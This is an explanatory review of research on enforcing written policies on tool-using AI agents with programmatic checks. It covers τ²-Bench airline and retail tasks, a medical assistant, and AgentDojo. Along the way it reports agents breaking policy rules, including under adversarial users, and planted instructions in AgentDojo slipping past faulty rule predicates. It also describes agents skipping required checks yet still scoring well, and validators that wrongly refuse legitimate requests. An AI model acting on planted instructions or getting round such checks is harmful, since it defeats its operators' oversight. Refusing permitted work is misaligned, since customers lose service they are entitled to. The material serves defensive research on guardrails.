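The rule about asking is one of several conditions on compensation in the airline policy from *τ²-Bench*. The agent can send a travel certificate if:

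- the customer is a silver or gold member, has travel insurance or flies business class;
- the customer complains about a cancelled or delayed flight, and the agent has confirmed the facts;
- in the case of a delay, the customer also wants to change or cancel the reservation, and the agent sends the certificate after doing so;
- the amount is $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight or $50 per passenger for a delay;
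- the customer explicitly asks for compensation.

A program can look up the customer's membership, insurance and cabin class, check the flight's status and calculate the amount. The condition on delays is harder to check because its wording is ambiguous. It could require the agent to change or cancel the reservation first, or only describe what usually happens.

Cao describes a task in which a gold member complained about a delay and the benchmark's answer key expected a $50 certificate with no change to the reservation. GPT-5 treated a reservation change as a prerequisite for the certificate in all four of its runs and failed each time. A later revision of the benchmark, τ³-bench, drops the certificate from the expected answer but keeps the policy's wording. A developer who encoded the policy from the old answer key would therefore have written the opposite rule from one who used the new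 key.

The airline can remove this kind of ambiguity without losing precision by deciding which rule it wants and writing it into the policy. Cao proposes adding a sentence that requires the agent to complete a change or cancellation before issuing compensation. A program can then search the log for a completed change or cancellation.

The condition that the customer must explicitly ask for compensation is difficult to check because a program has to recognise a request. Hong and colleagues suggest a cruder replacement: "Block compensation tools until the user's response exactly matches the word 'compensation'". An earlier version of the study, *Symbolic Guardrails for Domain-Specific Agents* by Hong, She and colleagues, required the customer only to mention the word. Both replacements are easy to program, but some invented messages show how they differ from the original condition.

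| Customer's message | Explicit request? | Exact match | Mention of the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Compensation" | Yes | Allows | Allows |
| "I'd like compensation for this delay." | Yes | Blocks | Allows |
| "How much will you pay me for this?" | Yes | Blocks | Blocks |
| "I don't want compensation, just get me home." | No | Blocks | Allows |

The exact match causes false refusals for customers who ask in a normal sentence. Accepting any mention of the word reduces false refusals but lets the agent issue a certificate to someone who has just declined one. A longer list of phrases would catch more requests, but customers would still ask in ways the list doesn't cover.

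Both replacements also block only the tool that issues compensation, whereas the original rule forbids the agent to offer it. An agent could still break the original rule without calling a tool, by writing "I can send you a $100 certificate" to a customer who had not asked for compensation. The customer might then reply "compensation", which would unblock the tool. The exact match also requires somebody to tell customers which word to type, and an agent that does so comes close to offering compensation.

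Hong and colleagues describe the replacement as weaker but more precise. They leave the choice to the engineer, who must weigh what a better solution would require against the remaining risk. The replacement, an exact match, restricts what the agent may say less than the original requirement does, but it restricts tool calls more, because it blocks many legitimate requests. *LEANGUARD* also reports that two of its rules for *τ²-Bench* are stricter than the benchmark's policy.

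An airline could instead add a "Request compensation" button and require a click before the tool runs. This would give the program a clear record, but customers who asked in the chat would have to ask again. The airline could also keep the original condition and have a language model or another classifier decide whether it holds. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule language that can call a classifier in this way. The program then applies the rule exactly, but the classifier may give it a wrong answer. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) makes the same distinction with the condition that a message contains personally identifying information, which only a fallible judge can evaluate.

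### Violations and completed tasks

In the third part of the study, Hong and colleagues ran agents with and without the checks. In the runs without checks, they let every call go through and recorded which ones a check would have blocked. Some checks needed an extra argument, such as the user's ID. For these, they paused the agent, asked the model to repeat the call with the extra argument, recorded the check's result and resumed from the original call. If the model could not supply the argument, they counted the run as a violation. If it did not repeat the call after five further tries, they recorded the result as unknown.

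The medical assistant had two versions without checks. One had two general tools that could send any read or write request to the records system, and the other had eight tools for specific operations. The version with checks used the same eight tools.

| Test and model | Violations without checks | Unknown | Tasks completed without checks | Tasks completed with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 0% | 36% | 48% |
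| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 10% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | – | 59% | 72% |
| Medical, GPT-5, two general tools | 39% | 9.7% | 64% | 67% |
| Medical, GPT-5, eight specific tools | 23% | 0.3% | 59% | 67% |

With the checks on, violations fell to zero in every test, which was guaranteed because the same checks that counted violations now blocked them. On the in-car test, a separate score for following the policy also rose, from 0.83 to 0.97. That score relies partly on a language model's judgement.

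The effect on completed tasks is more informative. On the airline test, which has only 50 tasks, GPT-5 gained one task and GPT-4o gained six, and even the larger gain could be due to chance. The improvements on the in-car test and over the eight specific medical tools are statistically significant. After reading the agents' logs, Hong and colleagues suggest that the error messages helped, because a blocked agent learned which rule it had broken and could try something else, while an agent without checks could finish with a wrong result.

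Other results support the weaker claim that checks do not have to reduce task success. *LEANGUARD* found no significant change in task success on *τ²-Bench* with Qwen models when its validator explained each refusal. But in the tests by He and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 completed fewer retail tasks with the AgentSpec monitor than with no safeguard.

The medical results also suggest that the choice of tools affects how often an agent breaks rules, even without a check. The agent broke a rule in 39% of tasks with the two general tools and 23% with the eight specific ones. The researchers also ran a random sample of 50 from 391 tasks, generated by a language model, in which a simulated user tries to talk the agent into breaking a rule. The agent broke a rule in 78% of the sampled tasks with the general tools and 62% with the specific ones.

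GPT-4o and GPT-5 are no longer current, and newer models would probably break fewer rules. GPT-5 improved greatly on GPT-4o but still broke a rule in one in five airline tasks, even though its instructions included the full policy.

For the medical assistant, "no violations" covers only 23 of the policy's 88 rules. Hong and colleagues had classified 34 as enforceable, but the benchmark's software already enforced one, and ten needed medical knowledge they lacked, such as the right dosage units for each drug. A program could easily check dosage units once a doctor or pharmacist had supplied the list. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, a later study, translated the same policy automatically and covered more of it.

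### 5,138 candidate requirements for one assistant

The researchers could sort the requirements already listed in the airline policy. For the medical assistant, they first had to produce a list, and their attempt to make it comprehensive shows how quickly such a list can grow.

They first asked GPT-5.2 for a policy based on the assistant's purpose and tools, and got 50 requirements. They then used System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a safety engineering method in which an analyst considers how a system could harm different people and derives requirements that would prevent those harms. An automated version, running on GPT-5, produced 5,138 candidate requirements for an assistant that needs only eight tools.

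Many of these were redundant, as the earlier version of the study notes. But somebody has to read the list to find out which ones, and at one minute each that would take about 86 hours. Hong and colleagues reduced it as follows:

1. They drew a random sample of 4%, or 205 candidates.
2. A program sorted these into ten groups of similar requirements, and a language model merged the overlapping ones, which left 77.
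3. They drew 20 of the 77 at random.
4. Many of the 20 combined several demands, so they split them into 43 separate requirements and removed five duplicates.

The remaining 38 and the original 50 made up the policy of 88. Because of two rounds of sampling, the policy draws on only about 1% of what the hazard analysis produced.

Merging cut the sample from 205 to 77. At the same rate, the full list would shrink to about 1,900. The true number is probably lower because a larger list contains more repetition, but the splitting in the last step would raise it. Even a complete review of the list would not prove that nothing was missing, because a language model generated the candidates and no medical expert checked them.

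Random sampling suited the researchers' purpose of finding out what kinds of requirement a program can enforce. A hospital could not choose its safety rules that way, because sampling is as likely to drop a requirement that prevents a serious injury as a trivial one. People with medical knowledge would have to decide which harms matter most and which candidate requirements to keep, and review the list whenever the assistant gained a new tool.

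## Translating a written policy into enforceable rules

Once an organisation has chosen its requirements, someone has to turn each sentence of the policy into a rule that a program can run. Engineers can do this by hand, but several research groups now have a language model do most of the writing. With either method, rules that look right can still give different results from the policy in some cases.

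### The standard for a correct translation

Christodorescu and colleagues call their standard of correctness mutual entailment. A formal policy P is a correct translation of a written policy N if:

for every reachable state s and every action a, P allows a in s exactly when N allows a in s

The state has to include the conversation as well as the database, because some rules depend on what the customer has said. Any disagreement between P and N leads to a false acceptance or a false refusal.

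A program can determine which actions the enforceable rules allow in any given state, but it can't do the same for the written policy, because the text needs interpreting. A language model can interpret the text, but then any comparison between the rules and the policy is only as reliable as the model.

The airline policy requires the agent to list the details and get an explicit yes before changing the booking database. Two research groups have translated this requirement into different rules, and a language model's audit of one group's results relied on a third interpretation.

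| Reading | One yes to two announced changes | A yes to an earlier change, then an unannounced one |
|---|---|---|
| Each attempted change uses up one yes (*NOMOS*) | Allows only the first change | Blocks |
| One yes covers every change the agent announced (the auditing model) | Allows both | Blocks |
| Any earlier yes is enough (Palumbo and colleagues) | Allows both | Allows |

The sentence clearly forbids the unannounced change, but it does not specify how many announced changes a single "yes" can approve, so someone at the airline has to decide that.

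Christodorescu and colleagues divide the remaining research into three problems, which they call grounding, checkability and synthesis.

Grounding means choosing the predicates and defining them. N and P can be compared only against an agreed set of predicates. This set must cover everything the agent can do and every concept the written policy uses but doesn't define. For an office assistant, those concepts might include "sensitive data" and "trusted websites".

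Comparing the formal rules with the written policy remains a matter of judgement, even after someone has chosen the predicates. Researchers might make that judgement more reliable by restricting the form of the written policy, the formal language or both. It is not yet known whether this would make the check good enough to support a meaningful guarantee.

Synthesis turns the written policy, N, into enforceable rules, P. Christodorescu and colleagues want a translator that limits how far its output can differ from the written policy and can revise that output as the policy changes. They write that existing systems usually ask a language model for a translation and use it without validating it.

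### From policy document to rules in four passes

*NOMOS*, published in October 2026 by researchers at the company Corners, addresses the narrower problem of whether each rule can work at all with the agent's tools. It does not try to prove that the formal policy matches the written one.

Each rule in this system lists the tools it covers, a predicate, and the policy sentence it came from. A rule is either a prohibition, which blocks a tool while the predicate is true, or a precondition, which blocks a tool until the predicate is true. When information is missing, a prohibition lets the call through and a precondition stops it. The system takes facts only from tool results and the customer's messages, so the agent cannot satisfy a rule by claiming that the customer agreed.

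The compiler works in four passes:

1. **Parse.** A program splits the policy into clauses and records which section each came from.
2. **Extract.** A language model proposes candidate rules for each clause. It can only complete a statement of the form "block when ...", using a condition from a fixed list, and a program works out the rule's type from that condition. In an earlier version without this restriction, some rules came out reversed and blocked the permitted case. The compiler runs this pass five times because the model's output varies.
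3. **Resolve.** A program checks each candidate against the descriptions of the tools and two tables about the predicates. It repairs or rejects the faulty ones, then keeps the rules that appeared in a majority of the five runs.
4. **Materialise.** A program writes out the surviving rules, each with its source sentence, and a report of every repair and rejection.

The third pass was needed in the retail test from *τ²-Bench*, where the agent serves customers of an online shop. The policy requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation by finding their ID from an email address or from a name and postcode. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated. These included the two lookups that perform the authentication, so no conversation could have got past its first step.

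The program finds this fault by checking the rule against a table, without having to understand the policy. The table lists the two tools that can make "the user is authenticated" true. The rule blocks both, so the program removes them from the rule. The repaired rule covers ten other tools. It may still be stricter than necessary, since it blocks product lookups before authentication and the researchers' own hand-written rules allow them.

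The airline test has no authentication tool, so a similar rule there would permanently block its tools. A larger commercial model produced such a rule for all 14 airline tools, but the compiler's checks removed it.

The check for deadlocks looks at one rule at a time, so it can miss two rules that block each other because each applies to the tool that would satisfy the other. The researchers built such a pair, and it passed every check.

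### How many candidate rules were faulty

The model generated 79 candidate rules for the airline and 53 for the shop. Most of the reduction to 10 and 5 rules came from merging duplicates, which are to be expected when a model processes each policy five times.

| Outcome | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate rules | 79 | 53 |
| Blocked the tool that would satisfy the rule; repaired | 0 | 4 |
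| Required approval for lookups; repaired | 5 | 0 |
| Read an argument the tool does not take | 8 | 1 |
| No tool could ever satisfy the rule; rejected | 5 | 0 |
| Covered every tool and could not be narrowed; rejected | 11 | 2 |
| **Structural defects in total** | **29 (37%)** | **7 (13%)** |
| Appeared in too few of the five runs; rejected | 3 | 1 |
| Merged with a duplicate | 42 | 45 |
| Rules in force | 10 | 5 |

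The researchers also compiled a separate, fixed set of candidates with and without the checks. With the checks, the compiler produced eight airline rules and four retail rules, all of which could function. Without them, it produced 14 airline rules and five retail rules, but eight of the airline rules and three of the retail rules could never work as intended.

Candidates from a stronger, commercial model still needed checking. Six of its 91 candidates referred to an argument that the tool does not take. The same kind of error appeared in candidates from Gemma 4 26B, the smaller model that the researchers mainly used, which a company can run on its own computers.

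Passing these checks shows only that a rule can function. The airline policy includes the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified." The compiler turned it into a rule that blocks the flight-update tool for every basic-economy reservation. But the agent also uses that tool to change a passenger's cabin, which the policy allows even for basic economy. When the researchers audited a sample of refusals, all 15 under this rule had blocked an attempt to change only the cabin, and at least four of those were false refusals.

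The researchers had also written a reference set of airline rules by hand, and it contained the same mistake. They ran both sets over recorded conversations of an agent without safeguards. The compiled rules blocked 228 calls, and the reference rules also blocked all 228. This agreement does not show that the translation is correct, because two formal policies can agree in every case and both depart from the written policy.

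### Violations before and after

The main experiment used Gemma 4 26B as both the agent and the simulated customer. The researchers ran each of the 50 airline tasks five times and each of the 114 retail tasks four times, then calculated the share of database-changing calls that broke the policy. They counted violations with the hand-written reference rules (16 for airline and 11 for retail), not with the compiled rules they were testing.

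| Test | Violations without the rules | Violations with the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 234 of 353 calls (66.3%) | 3 of 116 calls (2.6%) |
| Retail | 188 of 611 calls (30.8%) | 40 of 582 calls (6.9%) |

The violation rates without the rules depend heavily on how one reads the confirmation sentence. If a single "yes" can cover several announced changes, the rates are 36.8% for the airline and 13.6% for the shop. With the rules, they are 2.6% and 5.3%. The improvement is smaller on this reading but still large.

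On the airline tasks, the agent also made only a third as many changes once the rules were in force, because the rules blocked 226 attempts. Its average success rate still rose from 39.2% to 47.6%, though that difference could be due to chance. The estimated probability that four runs of the same task would all succeed rose from 21.2% to 34.4%, which is unlikely to be due to chance. On the retail tasks, the success rate fell from 52.4% to 50.2%, a difference that could be due to chance.

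The airline test may favor a strict validator, because an agent can do well on many of its tasks by refusing. When the researchers repeated the test with a second model, Llama 3.3 70B, the success rate rose from 22.8% without the rules to 46.8% with them. With the rules in force, the agent made only 28 changes to the database in 250 runs, yet 117 runs succeeded, so at least 89 of the successful runs changed nothing. The results are therefore weaker evidence about whether the rules allow the changes that customers are entitled to.

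The low violation rates also depend on what the reference rules cover. With the compiled rules in force, the first version of the retail reference set gave a violation rate of 3.3%. The researchers then audited 160 calls with the help of another language model and found that the reference set mishandled two requirements, one on where a refund may go and one that forbids exchanging an item for itself. Adding rules for both to the reference set raised the measured rate to 6.9%. The compiler had not produced a rule for either requirement, and violations of the two make up 21 of the 40 remaining retail violations.

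There may be other gaps of this kind. The compiler produced candidate rules from only six of the airline policy's eight sections and eight of the retail policy's twelve. Some of the remaining sections may contain nothing to enforce, but if both the compiled and the reference rules miss a requirement, nobody enforces it or counts its violations. Hong and colleagues found 42 requirements in the airline policy that a program could enforce. One compiled rule can cover several of them, but ten rules probably do not cover all 42.

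### Other ways to produce the rules

Engineers can also write each check by hand, as Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) did for the airline agent in *Reason Less, Verify More*. Palumbo and colleagues write policies in Datalog, a logical rule language, and their system, FORGE, evaluates them while the agent runs. *NOMOS* compares its method with three other systems. Winston and colleagues translate policies into constraints for a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold. Zwerdling and colleagues use a language model to write guard code that runs before a tool does. VeriGuard also uses generated code but adds a formal proof.

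| System | Who writes the rules | What happens before use | What runs at each call |
|---|---|---|---|
| *NOMOS* | A language model, choosing from fixed predicates | A program checks that each rule can function | A program that looks up facts |
| Reddy and colleagues | Engineers | No automatic check | Short Python functions |
| Palumbo and colleagues (FORGE) | Engineers, or a language model | Review for missing and unsupported rules | A Datalog engine |
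| Winston and colleagues | A language model guided by a person | The person guides the translation | A solver |
| Zwerdling and colleagues | A language model | The code must pass tests based on examples from a language model | The generated code |
| VeriGuard | A language model | A verifier proves that the code meets a contract | The generated code, with a language model supplying its inputs |

Reddy and colleagues hand-wrote four checks, which they call gates. The first blocks cancellations that the policy does not allow, the second checks baggage charges, the third stops the agent from changing the number of passengers, and the fourth requires the agent to read a record before changing it. Each gate receives a proposed tool call, queries the database, and either allows the call or returns a reason for refusing it.

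With GPT-4o-mini, the gates raised the success rate on the airline tasks from 29.6% to 42.0%. Repeating the experiment with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. Most of the improvement came from the 26 tasks on which at least one gate blocked a call, where the success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. GPT-5.2 also improved, from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers did not repeat that experiment.

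The hand-written rules varied widely in quality. The cancellation gate refused 161 calls, all correctly, and produced nearly all of the gain, while another gate was right in only 5% of its refusals. The gates also let a call through whenever their own code fails, which avoids extra false refusals but lets a bug silently disable a rule.

Reddy and colleagues found that gates added little in the retail test because the shop's tools already enforce their own conditions. For example, a cancellation tool rejects any order that is not pending. Yet *NOMOS* reports many retail violations. The findings are compatible because 84% of the retail calls that the compiled rules refused lacked a valid confirmation, and a tool with access only to its arguments and the order record cannot check whether the customer agreed.

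The *NOMOS* experiments also tested compiled and hand-written rules with the same agent, Gemma 4 26B. Its success rate on the airline tasks was 47.6% with the compiled rules, 42.8% with the 16 hand-written ones, and 46.4% with rules the commercial model compiled for about one dollar. Fifty tasks are too few to rank the three methods with confidence, but there is no sign that automatic translation made the agent less successful.

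**Datalog rules.** A Datalog rule derives a conclusion when all its conditions hold. In simplified form, one of FORGE's airline rules reads:

```
Deny(a) :- is_tool(a, "book_reservation"), not UserConfirmed().
```

A rule can block any call to the booking tool unless the predicate for the customer's confirmation is true. A rule's conditions can also refer to other rules or to the rule itself. This lets a policy track a piece of data through any number of messages and tool results, which a gate that checks only the current call and the database cannot do. FORGE keeps a graph of which events may have influenced which others, and evaluates the rules against it before each action.

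A language model can translate the written policy into Datalog, but Palumbo and colleagues do not guarantee that the translation is correct. The model can leave out a clause, misstate a condition or add a rule that the policy does not support. They recommend checking that each requirement has at least one rule and that the policy text justifies each rule. Because the rules are in Datalog, a program can also check them for contradictions and redundancy before anyone uses them.

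Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and ran every task four times with each model. Average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the retail tasks, although Gemini's rate on the airline tasks fell slightly, from 82.5% to 81.0%. FORGE refused at least one action in 33 of the 150 combinations of airline task and model, and average success in those rose by 31.1 percentage points. The typical check took less than a millisecond, so the richer rule language had little effect on speed.

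A solver suits requirements that combine several quantities, such as a limit on how many gift cards and certificates can pay for one booking. In Winston and colleagues' system, a person guides the language model as it translates the policy, and the solver then checks the constraints at every tool call. *NOMOS* describes both the human guidance and the solver as drawbacks that its own simpler checks avoid.

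Zwerdling and colleagues generate guard code for each tool and repair it until it passes a set of tests. A language model writes the examples of compliant and non-compliant behaviour on which the tests are based. A model that misreads a policy clause could make the same mistake in both the code and the examples, and the code would then pass. The researchers therefore scored the final code on 61 separate tests written by people.

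VeriGuard offers a stronger assurance about the code. Each policy needs a contract that states what holds before the code runs and what must hold afterwards. A verifier for Python programs tries to prove that the code satisfies the contract, and returns a counterexample if it does not. But when the agent runs, a language model converts the agent's data into the inputs the code expects. The proof does not cover this conversion, so correct code can still reach the wrong decision if its input is wrong.

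These approaches are hard to rank. Reddy and colleagues, Palumbo and colleagues and the *NOMOS* researchers all used the airline tasks, but with different agents and simulated customers, so their success rates are not comparable. VeriGuard's researchers tested it on other benchmarks and released no code, and nobody has yet compared Zwerdling and colleagues' system with *NOMOS* under the same conditions. The list leaves out systems that use a language model to judge each call, such as PolicyGuard, and one that translates policies into Cedar, a language for access rules with its own analysis program.

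### The predicates that people still have to write

*NOMOS* automates the step from a policy sentence to a rule, but the model can choose only from predicates that people have already defined. The researchers wrote 34 of them for three domains: the airline, the shop and a telecoms company. For each predicate, somebody has to supply:

- code that decides whether it is true, given the call and the known facts;
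- the list of tools that can make it true, if there are any;
- the names of the arguments it reads.

In the basic economy rule, for example, the predicate reads the reservation number from the call, and its code finds that reservation's cabin class in earlier tool results. No tool has to run first to satisfy the rule, so its list of such tools is empty. With this information, the compiler can confirm that the flight-update tool takes a reservation number and that the rule can function. Only the code that a person wrote connects the words "basic economy" to the airline's data.

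The researchers say that compiling the airline policy took 40 calls to a model on their own computers, at no charge. That figure covers the translation but not the work on the predicates. They have published the rules without the predicate code or the tables, so another company could not reuse the rules.

The other approaches need the same work in another form. Reddy and colleagues' cancellation gate has to determine the fare type, the time since booking, the insurance and whether the customer has flown. One FORGE rule forbids adding bags unless the customer asked for them, and someone had to write a predicate that recognises that request in the conversation. VeriGuard needs a contract for each policy.

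This work has to be repeated because most predicates are tied to one organisation's tools and records. A predicate for basic economy fares is useless to a shop, and a second airline would have to connect it to a different database. If an organisation changes its policy using only concepts it has already defined, it can recompile the policy. But if the new policy refers to a concept that has no predicate, such as "vulnerable customer", someone has to decide what it means and write code to detect it. Adding a tool or renaming an argument can also require changes to the tables.

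*NOMOS* describes this problem in moving its system to AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the material an agent reads. The benchmark covers banking, a workplace chat service, travel and office work. *NOMOS* defines a separate set of six predicates for it. The four written for banking could not express a rule about web links in a message, so the paper adds two more for the other areas.

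Even then, some of the rules had no effect. One predicate tested whether the recipient of a message or payment was unknown by reading an argument called "recipient", but in the email tool that argument is named "recipients". The predicate found no value, evaluated to false, and let every email through. On the chat service, all 15 successful attacks passed through a rule with this kind of mismatch. The researchers added a check that detects the mismatch and substitutes a broader predicate, which stopped those attacks but also blocked many legitimate tasks.

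A predicate's code can also check less than its name suggests. The researchers' "action requested by user" predicate is meant to block changes that the user never asked for. For most tools, its code looks for a word such as "update" or "pay" in the user's messages, or for an instruction to act on a document. In one test, the user had asked the agent to send an email, and planted text told the agent to create a calendar entry. The rule allowed the entry because the user had requested a change of some kind. It also refused a user's request to "add an event" because "add" was not among the words it looked for. Both errors are in the predicate's code, which the compiler's structural checks never examine. The researchers also replay compiled rules over recorded conversations to look for excessive refusals, but they did not do so for AgentDojo.

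## Testing what the rules miss and what they wrongly refuse

The structural checks in *NOMOS* can show that a rule works with the agent's tools, but not how often the rule gives the wrong verdict. Measuring that requires two error rates, because false acceptances are counted as a share of unacceptable calls, while false refusals are counted as a share of acceptable calls.

### Two error rates for 1,000 calls

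Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 tool calls, of which 20 are unacceptable. A validator with a false acceptance rate of 10% and a false refusal rate of 5% lets through 2 of the 20 unacceptable calls and blocks 49 of the 980 acceptable ones. The table compares it with three other validators on the same calls.

| Validator | False acceptance rate | False refusal rate | Harmful calls let through | Useful calls blocked | Correct verdicts |
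|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 20 | 0 | 98.0% |
| The example | 10% | 5% | 2 | 49 | 94.9% |
| A stricter one | 5% | 15% | 1 | 147 | 85.2% |
| Refuses everything | 0% | 100% | 0 | 980 | 2.0% |

The validator that accepts everything gives the most correct verdicts because harmful calls are rare, so overall accuracy is a poor guide. The stricter validator stops one more harmful call than the example validator but blocks 98 more useful ones. That is worthwhile only if a harmful call does more than 98 times as much damage as blocking a useful one, which is plausible for a large, irreversible payment.

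A low false refusal rate per call can still interrupt many tasks. If each task needs ten calls and the errors are independent, a 5% rate interrupts about 40% of tasks at least once. The agent may recover by trying something else, so testers also have to count completed tasks.

The false acceptance rate is harder to estimate because there are so few harmful calls to test. Even if a validator stopped all 20 in the example, its actual rate could be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 harmful calls without a miss. If two calls in every hundred are harmful, a tester would need about 15,000 ordinary calls to find that many. A tester can write harmful cases instead, but the result then depends on how closely those cases resemble what the agent will do in practice.

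Someone also has to decide which test calls are acceptable. *NOMOS* reports an audit of its reference rules in which the rules and a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, disagreed on 77 of 159 calls. After a check of the records, 30 disagreements were attributed to mistakes by the model and 3 to mistakes in the rules. Another 43 came from different readings of the policy, and more than half of those were about how many changes one "yes" can approve. The remaining disagreement was unresolved.

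### A medical policy translated into Cedar

A high number of blocked calls is weak evidence for a validator unless someone also counts how many of those calls were useful. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) measured only the blocking. They work at Sondera, a company that publishes software for enforcing rules on agents. They translated the 88-rule medical policy from Hong and colleagues into Cedar, an open-source authorisation language from Amazon Web Services.

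A program first derives a Cedar schema from the tool definitions. The schema lists the actions and the data that a rule can refer to. The translation then runs in a loop:

1. **Generator.** Gemini 3 Pro receives the schema, the tool definitions, the agent's instructions and the policy, and writes candidate rules.
2. **Deterministic critic.** Cedar's own tools check the syntax, compare the rules with the schema, and look for rules that conflict or can never have an effect. Any errors go back to the generator, which can retry up to three times.
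3. **Model critic.** Gemini 2.5 Flash judges whether the rules match the meaning of the policy, using a fixed rubric. A second call to the same model checks that judgement.

The researchers also had Claude Opus 4.7 copy restrictions that appear in the earlier study's software but not in the written policy. They then took recorded runs from the three versions of the medical assistant that Hong and colleagues had tested and replayed them through the complete set of rules. The table covers only runs in which the assistant tried to write to the medical records.

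| Tasks | Version of the assistant | Runs with a write | Blocked by the Cedar rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Two general tools | 89 | 89 |
| Ordinary | Eight specific tools | 84 | 79 |
| Ordinary | Eight tools with hand-written checks | 86 | 85 |
| Adversarial | Two general tools | 34 | 34 |
| Adversarial | Eight specific tools | 33 | 33 |
| Adversarial | Eight tools with hand-written checks | 32 | 32 |

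Mondl and colleagues attribute the high numbers to wider coverage. The hand-written checks enforced only 23 of the 88 rules, so runs that passed them could still break others. But a validator that refused every write would have blocked all 358 runs in the table, compared with 352 for the Cedar rules. The score therefore can't be used to tell a careful translation from one that leaves the assistant unable to update records.

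The ordinary tasks make this a serious concern, because none of them was designed to provoke a violation. Hong and colleagues scored about 201 of the 300 ordinary runs (67%) with hand-written checks as successful. The Cedar rules blocked 167 of those 300 runs and allowed the other 133, so they must have blocked at least 68 successful ones. Some of these may have broken a rule on the way to the right result, but the study does not separate them from false refusals.

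The published rules suggest that both kinds of refusal occurred. The two rules that fired most often, 416 times each, both require that before a write, the assistant has restated the patient's record number and date of birth and the user has confirmed in their latest message. A write without that confirmation breaks the policy.

Another pair of rules can block a legitimate request. One, copied from the earlier software, says that if a service request, such as an order for a test, states a priority, it must be "stat", meaning immediate. The other forbids "stat" unless the user asked for urgency. A routine order can therefore satisfy both rules only if it leaves the priority out. Because some requests satisfy both, a search for outright contradictions would not find the problem. The rule that requires "stat" fired 280 times.

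For ordinary tasks with the hand-written checks, the rules blocked 167 runs, of which only 85 contained a write. These totals imply that the rules can block a run without a write, although Mondl and colleagues say this cannot happen. Some of the published rules cover lookups, including one that forbids requests for more than 50 records at a time.

The researchers acknowledge that overly strict rules can lead developers to switch off the protection. They could have measured that risk by labelling the refused calls as acceptable or unacceptable, or by running the assistant with the rules in force and counting completed tasks.

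### Replaying successful sessions

*NOMOS* checks new rules for false refusals before putting them into use. A program applies the rules to each call in recorded sessions where an agent without safeguards completed its task. For each combination of rule and tool, the program calculates the share of calls the rule would have refused and flags the combination if that share is at least 90%. The test takes almost no computation because it reuses existing sessions and doesn't involve a language model.

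The replay exposed a serious error in a rule for a telecoms company. Under the company's policy, the agent must "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request". The compiler had turned this into a ban on sending a payment request while a bill is overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one. The rule passed every structural check because it named a real tool and a condition that a program could evaluate, but it blocked 47 of 49 payment requests in the replay.

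The same rule covered the tool that restores a suspended phone line, where it refused none of 44 calls. The researchers therefore recommend removing the rule from the payment tool only, because deleting it entirely would also remove a useful restriction on restoring lines.

The test flagged nothing in the airline or retail rules. The airline's confirmation rule had the highest refusal rate, refusing 5 of 6 bookings. Most refusals in both domains came from the strict reading of the confirmation requirement.

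Replay has several blind spots:

- It cannot judge a rule on a tool that no successful session used. The airline's confirmation rule also covers travel certificates, but no successful session issued one.
- The 90% threshold catches rules that refuse nearly everything and misses those that are wrong less often. The basic-economy rule, which wrongly blocked some cabin changes, stayed below it.
- After a refusal, a real agent would try something else, but the recorded session continues unchanged. The replay therefore cannot predict how many tasks the agent would complete.
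- A successful session can contain violations, so a refusal may be correct. Of the 239 retail runs that succeeded without safeguards, 52 broke at least one reference rule.

Successful sessions are also a poor test for false acceptances, since an empty set of rules would pass. To measure these, the researchers compared the compiled rules with their hand-written reference rules over all the recorded sessions. The compiled rules accepted 6 of the 234 airline calls that the reference rules refused (2.6%) and 37 of the 190 in retail (19.5%). Both false acceptance rates are too low if the reference rules also miss violations.

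The researchers also report a stricter success rate, which counts only runs that complete the task without breaking a reference rule. On the airline tasks, this rate rose from 32.4% without the compiled rules to 47.6% with them. In retail it rose from 41.0% to 47.8%, even though the plain success rate fell slightly. But on the looser reading of the confirmation requirement, the stricter retail rate was already 47.1% without the compiled rules.

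### Successful runs with a missing check

An agent can also reach the right result by luck, without breaking any rule that a reference set would detect. In *Near-Miss*, Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026) call this a near-miss. In their example, a customer asks the airline agent to cancel a reservation and says he made it this morning. The agent cancels it without looking up the booking date. If the customer is telling the truth, the cancellation is valid under the 24-hour rule.

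The benchmark's scorer compares the final database with the expected one. The database is the same whether or not the agent looked up the date, so a run that skipped the lookup still gets full marks. But the same agent would also have cancelled for a customer who lied about the date.

Rabinovich and colleagues, who work at IBM Research, detect near-misses with guard code from the system by Zwerdling and colleagues. Their method works as follows:

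1. Find each call in the recorded run that changes data.
2. Run that tool's guard code with the same arguments.
3. When the guard code needs a lookup, search the earlier part of the run for the same lookup, or for another tool result with the same information.
4. If there is none and the final database is still correct, count the run as a near-miss.

The search has to allow for alternative sources. For instance, an agent can learn that a flight is available from the flight-status tool or from a search that lists all available flights on the route, but a customer's statement doesn't count.

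The researchers had language models write the code for this search, and the results depended heavily on which model wrote it. One researcher labelled about 400 runs by hand and found near-misses in 7% of them. Code written by Claude Sonnet 4 matched these labels exactly. Code written by GPT-5.1-Codex flagged all the real cases but raised so many false alarms that the measured near-miss rate was 17% for one agent and 20% for the other.

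The main experiment used the code from Claude Sonnet 4 and ran 50 airline tasks four times with each of six models.

| Agent | Runs that changed data, of 200 | Near-misses, share of those runs | Near-misses, share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-chat | 98 | 17.3% | 8.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 97 | 14.4% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85 | 14.0% | 6.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 116 | 12.1% | 7.0% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 93 | 8.6% | 4.0% |
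| Qwen2.5-72b | 144 | 8.4% | 6.1% |

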